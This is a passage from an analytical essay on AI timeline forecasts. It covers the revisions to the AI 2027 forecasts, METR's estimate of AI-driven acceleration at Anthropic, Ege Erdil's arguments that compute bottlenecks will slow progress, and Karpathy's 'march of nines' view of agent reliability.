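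The model's weak point is its estimate of the present uplift. A METR trial measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between the trial result, which is probably too low, and the survey average, which is probably too high.

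The AI Futures Project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement supports those dates only weakly, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views.

### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their median dates for automated coding several times:

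| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row is for a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder, so the move to later dates in 2025 was larger than it looks. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, followed a similar path. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. In April 2026, both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier.

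The authors' modal year for AGI was 2027, and their medians were already later when the scenario came out. Several newspapers mixed up these figures, which made this history look like a retreat from a confident prediction. They also reported the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but the AI Futures Project pointed out in January 2026 that the date used Lifland's settings. Voss's headline, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, gives a year later than any median for AGI that Kokotajlo has recorded since late 2020. Articles that correctly reported his January median were out of date if they appeared after April.

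The authors are partly to blame. They called the scenario *AI 2027*, reported their medians much less prominently, and didn't add a note explaining the difference until November 2025. As late as August 2026, Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that people could debate whether the scenario's dates meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

### Grading the scenario

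The scenario contains enough specific predictions to be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each measured quantity with its predicted path and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure groups predictions by category, while counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. As more data came in, the overall figure rose to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August.

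A critic on Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17% of its predicted level, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction kept the average up. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is a fair point about AI's usefulness, but revenue can grow quickly without AI speeding up AI research. The grade for research speed was still poor in the summer of 2026, though the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

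### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence on research speed arrived in November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

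METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) traces the estimate to Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

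METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI is even less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had warned that the apparent jump might come from one model, Claude Mythos, and an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. METR's conclusion about compute counts against that explanation, though outsiders can't check the reasoning.

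Readers can't see some of the material behind METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its general conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing material. But METR also reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might still be unsure what it showed. METR itself didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

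Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

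### The November forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

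From METR's figures, the AI Futures Project estimates that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number, 2^0.8 = 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range, 2.4 at the high end, and 1.3 if the figure of 1.4 for all developers is the better measure.

Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. In Kwa's model, research output rises with labour raised to a power of at most 0.35, so AI would have to make labour at least 4.6 times as productive to multiply output by 1.7.

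The authors' own model had not predicted this. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, reality was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although research speed had been the scenario's worst grade. The authors tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
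| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the level of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method is the most detailed and probably the least trustworthy. If fewer than one simulation in 25 matches what happened, keeping only those few makes sense only if the model's structure is right and its settings were wrong, but the structure itself may be wrong. The authors looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the dates get later if they keep only simulations with a modest 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

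The simpler methods don't depend on the model in this way, and most of them also give 2027. But they mostly extend a short recent trend, much of it measured at one company. They also assume that AI will get better at choosing research directions as steadily as it gets better at well-specified tasks. That assumption is doubtful, because AI models failed to design useful evaluations for METR.

### Responsiveness or instability

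The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed direction or pace four times in twenty months, which could mean that the group responds to evidence or that its method is unstable. One test is whether its forecasters said in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move to earlier dates if benchmark trends kept up their pace or AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and that he was eager for better data on coding uplift. By April, the horizon trend had kept up its pace and the group had moved its dates earlier, as a forecaster should.

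The 2025 move to later dates is harder to defend. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did, so the earlier model was wrong in ways the group could have found in April 2025. The group deserves credit for publishing the corrections, and Lifland deserves some for not trusting the first model, since his own forecast for the superhuman coder was later than the model's. But if fixing a model can move its date by five years, it shouldn't persuade anyone of a particular year.

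Lifland's record shows a different weakness. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then moved earlier five times in a row, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. A forecaster who takes full account of each piece of news should be surprised in both directions, so this run suggests that Lifland reacted too little each time.

The revisions are small, though, compared with the uncertainty the project reported all along. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. A headline that gives only the median makes a two-year shift look like a reversal.

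The November revision was large, at least for Lifland. In August he had given the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Suppose that this implied a 15% chance of the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, by the end of 2027, and that he now gives it 55%. Justifying that change would take new evidence about seven times as likely if the milestone arrives by then as if it doesn't. METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on the authors, but its finding has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 and most of the support for it is secret, so it probably isn't that strong on its own.

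Other people's revisions add less support than the same number of independent revisions would. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many sceptics and several people who moved their forecasts to earlier dates in the following days. Those who moved were largely responding to the same document, so if METR's estimate is too high, their forecasts are probably too early.

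## Ege Erdil's case for longer timelines

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that AI will keep speeding up AI research. Ege Erdil doubts that this can go far without many more chips and much more data. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the median date for automating all remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance within ten. He wrote that most people would consider this early and only the AI field would consider it late.

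Erdil made this argument as a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He then co-founded Mechanize, which planned to help automate labour, according to *You Better Mechanize*. By November 2026 he was working at Google DeepMind. He expects AI to replace human work and disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about how soon.

### Abilities that tests leave out

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a discussion between Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett, whose timelines were among the shortest there. They each estimated how long it would be until the economy grew by more than 5% a year for a couple of years. Erdil's median was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

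Erdil expected longer timelines mainly because AI had made little progress on abilities people rarely think to measure. Exams and job interviews test abilities that vary between people, such as mathematics. Most paid work also depends on being able to carry out a simple plan and change it when something goes wrong, but exams and interviews seldom test this because almost everyone can do it.

These abilities may also be the hardest to automate. Moravec's paradox, an old observation from robotics, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, because evolution had so long to perfect the abilities involved. Erdil suggests that small differences between people are a sign of such a task. People differ little at using a fork, for example, but widely at chess, where programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion.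 Human brains hardly differ in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that natural selection never favoured chess ability.

Models in early 2025 did fail at surprisingly simple tasks. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in *Pokémon Red*, although its training data contained plenty of walkthroughs. In another test, a model could pay $1 to open any of ten files, one of which held a password worth $3. Finding the password takes five or six tries on average, so it makes sense to open none. Models usually opened files anyway and lost money.

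Erdil said a clear, rapid trend in this kind of ability would change his mind, especially if models began to do well at games whose walkthroughs they had never seen. That makes his claim testable. Part of it is already out of date, because the best models now do well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though those games are much smaller in scope than a job.

### Barnett's reply

Barnett agreed about most of the failures but expected many to disappear within a few years. As he roughly saw it, AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such areas remained, he estimated, AI might be 10 to 15 years from doing everything.

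Erdil answered that progress in those three areas had taken a billionfold increase in computing power, or a thousandfold each. Developers could probably manage a little more than another thousandfold by 2030, after which growth would have to slow. He therefore expected AI to master one more area by then, and guessed that it wouldn't be the ability to act on plans. He also expected the list of missing abilities to grow. Questions like LeCun's about pushed objects had once looked like a crucial test, but models learned to answer them and the economy changed little.

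Neither man's count of areas means much, because the number depends on how finely one divides up intelligence. Their disagreement is better described as being about how much training in one area helps in others. Barnett expected it to help a lot, but Erdil pointed out that models could solve hard mathematical problems yet had never, as far as he knew, proposed an interesting new definition.

Barnett also asked why Erdil didn't move all the way to an earlier date, since the evidence kept moving his forecast in that direction. Erdil's median wait for AI that could do any remote job had been 40 years in November 2023 (about 2063) and was now 30 (about 2055). He replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. A month later his article said 20 years (about 2045), and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. The milestones differ slightly, but each forecast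 was earlier than the last, as in Lifland's record, which suggests that Barnett was right to ask.

### Extrapolating from revenue

Erdil wanted to extrapolate something closer to economic value than a benchmark score. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to most of the industry. He then estimated how much revenue would correspond to automating all remote work. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. Erdil multiplied this by four to get about $30 trillion for the world, then cut it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

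Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion would take 7.6 doublings, or seven to eight years at one doubling a year. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Erdil thought it most plausible that the growth rate of AI revenue would fall by about 30% with each doubling.

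The date is more sensitive to that figure than he allows. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 34 |
| 50% | 209 |

Erdil wrote that any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade forecast, but a 10% slowdown gives a date in the mid-2030s. The last row roughly corresponds to adding the same dollar amount every year, as Nvidia had done between early 2023 and the time he wrote. He rejected that trend as far too pessimistic.

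Erdil also estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 equalled only four million human brains, assuming a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for online research. He expects AI to need at least as much computation as people at first for everyday work. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the computation of all human brains. Only a minority of people do remote work, so these figures would also fit an earlier date.

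### Why chips may limit research

Both extrapolations would fail if AI suddenly sped up AI research. Erdil gave a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He thinks a researcher's job is messier than people assume, and that research needs experiments, which need chips.

Kwa's formula for the speed-up of research assumes that AI does its share of the work almost instantly. If AI instead makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, work that used to take one unit of time takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the speed-up is

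1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

In a ten-month project with four months of thinking and coding and six months of waiting for experiments, *s* is 0.4. If AI makes the thinking and coding twice as fast, the project takes eight months, a speed-up of 1.25. If it makes them ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 months, a speed-up of 1.56. Even if *k* is unlimited and they take no time, the experiments still take six months, so the speed-up is only 1.67. For AI alone to double the pace with no extra chips, *s* would have to be at least 0.5. A naive reading of METR's Anthropic estimate in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, might suggest such a doubling.

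Experiments act like the part that doesn't speed up because each one occupies chips for a certain time, no matter how clever its designer is. If a lab adds a million AI researchers but no chips, more experiments wait in the queue and the chips finish no more than before. The AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with the experiments for them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

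Erdil thinks many important algorithms help only at large scale, so small experiments may not be able to replace large ones. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. A researcher with a small budget could test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

### Whether better ideas can replace chips

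The speed-up formula assumes that every advance needs a fixed amount of chip time. But better researchers could choose more informative experiments and stop hopeless ones early. And if a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a given model, a lab can train twice as many on the same chips. In the ten-month project, if AI made the thinking and coding instant and also halved the chip time, the work would take three months, a speed-up of 3.3.

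Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses this with a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight α reflects the importance of computing power, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. With *K* fixed at 1 and ρ at −1, this is the same as the speed-up formula, with 1 − α as *s* and *L* as *k*. Whenever ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. If α is 0.5, the limits are:

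| ρ | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI had used a ρ of −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing. Forethought considers any limit below ten times implausible for AI research and thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. That range is a judgement about what unlimited brilliant labour could achieve, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

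A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms don't make more of them possible because the largest models grow too. Forethought has a good answer, which is that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

The available data don't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies divided their resources between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means labour can readily replace chips and a value near 0 means it can't. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted computing power and about zero when they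 counted experiments near the size of the largest models. They had only 27 observations and had to assume research always used a third as much computing power as training.

That difference can reverse the forecast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below it. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research, so doubling labour alone raises the total input by only 26%. That cuts the returns by about two-thirds, to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would fade.

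Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the feedback is now. They find that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If doubling research effort doubles efficiency, the process sustains itself only when those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by roughly 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised research effort by around 9%, so doubling efficiency raises it by only about half. This is evidence against an explosion having already begun, but the gain per point has been rising.

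A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Erdil would be right about the bottleneck if teams with ten times the labour but no extra chips soon stalled, and wrong if they pulled far ahead and stayed ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this test cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips or both would be cheaper still. Companies could also check how well results from small experiments predict results at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much each bottleneck slows them.

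### The debate with Kokotajlo

In November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed these questions on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. On the podcast itself, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance over three years to a more specific event, in which a fixed stock of chips yields something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected the faster progress that followed to quickly remove other weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people need.

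Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and can control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both think their probabilities aren't hugely different and that either is high enough for the world to need a serious plan. They also agree that countries which may need a global treaty on superintelligence should stop antagonising China. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagree about how well AI would treat people if it became far more powerful than them, and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of today's models is a good guide to that.

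Most of this agreement doesn't show in Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians, which are more than a decade apart. Kokotajlo expects the explosion before 2029, and Erdil expects full automation in 2040. But Erdil puts 20% on an explosion in the next two years or so, which is about ten percentage points a year. If the two milestones are close enough together to treat as one, he spreads only another 30 points over the following dozen years, or two to three a year, so his most likely years are the same as Kokotajlo's. In 2025 he similarly called the next five years the most likely five-year period for transformative AI, because computing power couldn't keep growing so fast for long. To move from 20% to 50%, he would need evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if one isn't.

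Many decisions would also be the same whether the probability is 20% or 50%. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of the disaster, so one that costs a tenth of that loss is worth taking at either probability. On this reasoning, Erdil and Kokotajlo should disagree only about precautions that cost between a fifth and about half of the loss. They do disagree about a pause, which is among the most expensive precautions anyone has proposed, though their different expectations of how AI will treat people probably contribute too.

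## Andrej Karpathy and the reliability of agents

Andrej Karpathy bases his forecast on about fifteen years of hearing people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out, rather than on revenue figures and chip counts as Erdil does. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult and said that, averaging it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me", which he admitted was intuition.

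Karpathy was reacting to people who had called 2025 the year of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate, and by an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. Willison (2025), a programmer who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, pointed out that he and Karpathy were using different definitions. Willison meant a coding program that runs tools in a loop, and good ones already existed. Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, that a decade is far too long to wait for agents unless the word means AGI. Karpathy's definition is very nearly that, since a company that could give AI the work of any office employee would have most of what people mean by AGI.

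### What Karpathy thought was missing

Karpathy named several deficits:

- Agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and were weak with anything other than text.
- They had no continual learning. People seem to turn the day's events into lasting memory during sleep, but a model starts each session from scratch.
- They relied too heavily on what they had memorised from the internet and did badly on anything unlike it. Karpathy wanted to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.
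- They had no culture. Models didn't write books for other models, or set one another harder and harder problems.

He was also scathing about reinforcement learning. If three of a model's hundred attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, training strengthens every step in those three, including any mistakes. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped. Karpathy called the method terrible but better than everything before it. Consistent with that view, his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December, put reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards first among the year's changes.

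Karpathy's doubts about computer use go back to his early years at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and succeeded too rarely to learn anything. Developers now build such agents on top of large language models, which didn't exist then. Karpathy concluded that the field had repeatedly tried to build complete agents too early, and he suspected that parts were still missing.

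His complaint about memorised knowledge came from a newer project, nanochat, which he had just released. It has about 8,000 lines of code covering every stage of building a simple ChatGPT clone. He spent a little over a month on it and found that coding agents hindered him more than they helped. Nanochat trains on eight chips that have to share their results. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need and used outdated functions. They did better at routine code and at rewriting one part in Rust. He knew Rust less well, but he had a working version in another language and tests to catch mistakes.

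Patel pointed out that this mattered for forecasts like *AI 2027*, which depend on AI automating AI research. If agents are worst at code that nobody has written before, they are worst at the code that research needs. Karpathy agreed and said this was partly why his timelines were longer.

### Between the house parties and the deniers

Fortune (2025) called the interview a "sobering assessment" and linked it to talk of an AI bubble. But Karpathy had told Patel that he didn't know of any overbuilding and expected people to use the computing power that companies were adding. He said he sounded pessimistic only because he was reacting to very short timelines on social media, which he attributed largely to fundraising and attention-seeking. Understanding AI interpreted his remarks as frustration with both extremes of the debate.

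In a clarification posted on 18 October, Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, but "still quite optimistic" compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". Dan Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, welcomed this as a middle position, and it is probably the plainest public statement of one. In the same post, which Newcomer quotes, Karpathy wrote that he lived in an "intermediate world" where he wanted to collaborate with language models, while the industry lived in a future where humans were useless.

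If Karpathy's ten years is five to ten times as long as the house-party forecasts, the guests expected AGI in one or two years, as Mowshowitz noted. Few published forecasts were that early. Three months later, Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, had a median of December 2030 for AGI. That was about five years away, or half as long as Karpathy's forecast. Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, well before LEAP's 2050 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047, so the forecast that newspapers found sobering was more optimistic than those of most experts polled.

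Karpathy's position is more useful than a compromise between two groups because he says what agents lack and, in some cases, why current training doesn't supply it. Being halfway between two groups doesn't by itself make a position more likely to be right, and what counts as halfway depends on which groups one chooses. Karpathy is less clear about what would show that a deficit was gone. The closest he comes to a test is whether you would hire the agent as an intern.

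### The march of nines

Self-driving cars gave Karpathy many of his intuitions about timing. A truck drove itself in a demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. Around 2014, a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. More than a decade later, he said, Waymo had few cars, they didn't yet pay for themselves, and people in remote centres were still helping them.

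Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each further nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and in his experience each takes about as much work as the last. A demonstration needs only the first nine. He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three in five years.

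The idea matters more for agents than for a single answer, because an agent's task has many steps. LeCun's formula for tokens applies here too: if each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent of one another, and any error ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Quintin Au of the data company Scale AI gave a popular example, repeated in *OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy says it will take a decade before* (2025), in which an agent with a 20% chance of error per action completes five actions only about a third of the time. With better agents, the results are:

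| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | between 6 and 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from solving *p*ⁿ = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. Each additional nine multiplies the length of task an agent can manage by about ten. So if every nine takes the same amount of work, steady work produces exponential growth in task length, and Karpathy's account of slow progress is compatible with METR's steep curve. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon grows tenfold in 23 months. Tesla's two or three nines in five years work out to one every 20 to 30 months, about the same pace.

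An example shows how this could lead to a forecast of roughly a decade. If a year of office work consists of 120,000 one-minute steps, an agent would need a little over five nines of reliability per step to have even odds of finishing the year without an error. Starting from two nines, it would need about 3.2 more, which would take five to eight years at Tesla's pace, or about three and a half years if horizons doubled every four months.

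Neither assumption behind the formula holds very well. Errors aren't independent. In nanochat, one misunderstanding produced the same mistake again and again. An agent that always fails at a third of projects and makes no errors on the rest will succeed at two-thirds of them, however long they are. Errors also don't always ruin a task. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. The agent has gained a nine of reliability without improving its first attempts. Human employees also rely on correcting their mistakes, since none of them gets through a year without making one.

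Patel doubted the comparison with cars for other reasons. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply, and that another copy of a program costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about cost but was less sure how much general understanding the models supplied. He also thought that serious software, like self-driving, needs many nines of reliability, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

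### The reversal in December 2025

Within weeks, Karpathy was using agents for most of his programming. According to *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a set of notes on one of his posts, agents did about 20% of his coding in November 2025 and about 80% in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the agents, particularly Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", though he added some caveats.

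Karpathy's example, described in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the request in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, dealt with the problems that came up and delivered a finished program. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

Simple arithmetic shows how a modest improvement in reliability could feel this abrupt. Suppose a programmer has a job that takes four hours by hand, or 100 steps for an agent. Explaining the job to the agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another two hours cleaning up and then does the job by hand. With 99% success per step, the agent finishes the job 37% of the time, and the programmer spends 4.3 hours on average, more than without the agent. With 99.7% success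 per step, it finishes 74% of the time, and the average falls to 2.1 hours. The improvement is hardly noticeable in a single step, but it now saves the programmer about half the time on each job, which is a strong reason to hand over all such jobs at once.

The same arithmetic may explain why Willison was already happy with agents in October. A person whose tasks are shorter, or whose agents' mistakes are easier to spot, crosses the threshold earlier. The arithmetic also means Karpathy's experience doesn't show when most of the progress happened. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.3% gains about half a nine, and developers could have been working towards it all year.

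The models may still have improved suddenly rather than gradually. Karpathy attributed the change to better quality, coherence over long tasks and "tenacity", and an agent that keeps working until it solves a problem has to recover from its errors along the way. Recovery is easier in programming than in most work, because a program that fails a test produces an error message within seconds. If an agent misjudges a client, the mistake may not show for months, so the same improvement could help much less in other jobs.

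### What he took back

According to Wiblin, Karpathy went from calling agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months. In October, Karpathy had said the earlier tools were no net help on nanochat, but in a 2026 interview reported in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he looked back on them as "kind of helpful".

Karpathy retracted his judgement of coding agents. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn his ten-year estimate for AGI or given a new date, and several of the larger deficits on his list seem to have remained after he changed his mind. In November 2026, Patel (2026) still said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lacked basic learning abilities and were less productive as a result, even though he expected superintelligence by 2030. METR's time horizons were also still far shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for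 software tasks.

Agents therefore became useful for programming before anyone was known to have developed what Karpathy thought AGI required. Read as a forecast for the next ten years, his October remark that agents "just don't work" would have been wrong by Christmas, but his list of what an artificial employee would need has remained much more accurate.

The two judgements are partly connected. Weakness at unfamiliar code was one of his reasons for expecting a long wait, so if that weakness has gone, his own argument implies an earlier date. The dashboard is poor evidence that it has, because such programs are common and nanochat was unusual. His choice of job is more informative. In October 2025 he doubted that he could add much at an AI lab and was working on education instead. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pre-training team. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy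 joins Anthropic* (2026), that team handles the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. Quartz (2026) reports that he was to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Seven months earlier, he had found agents least helpful for similar work.

He wrote in his announcement of the move that the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative", which is consistent with AGI arriving in either 2029 or 2035. Any date he gives from now on will come from an employee of a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon. He complained to Patel about this kind of incentive.

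## Dwarkesh Patel and learning on the job

Karpathy's list of missing abilities included continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him, had already centred his own forecast on it. Patel isn't an AI researcher, but he talks to many of them on his podcast, where some guests expect AGI in two years and others in twenty. Between June 2025 and November 2026, he changed his forecast date substantially but barely changed his view of the bottleneck.

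### The June 2025 essay

Patel (2025) began *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* with his own experience of spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast. The tools tidied automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post and drafted essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained language tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten at them.

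A new employee might also start at five out of ten, but would get better. Patel's video editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what his audience liked. A model stays as good as it was on its first day until its maker releases a new one.

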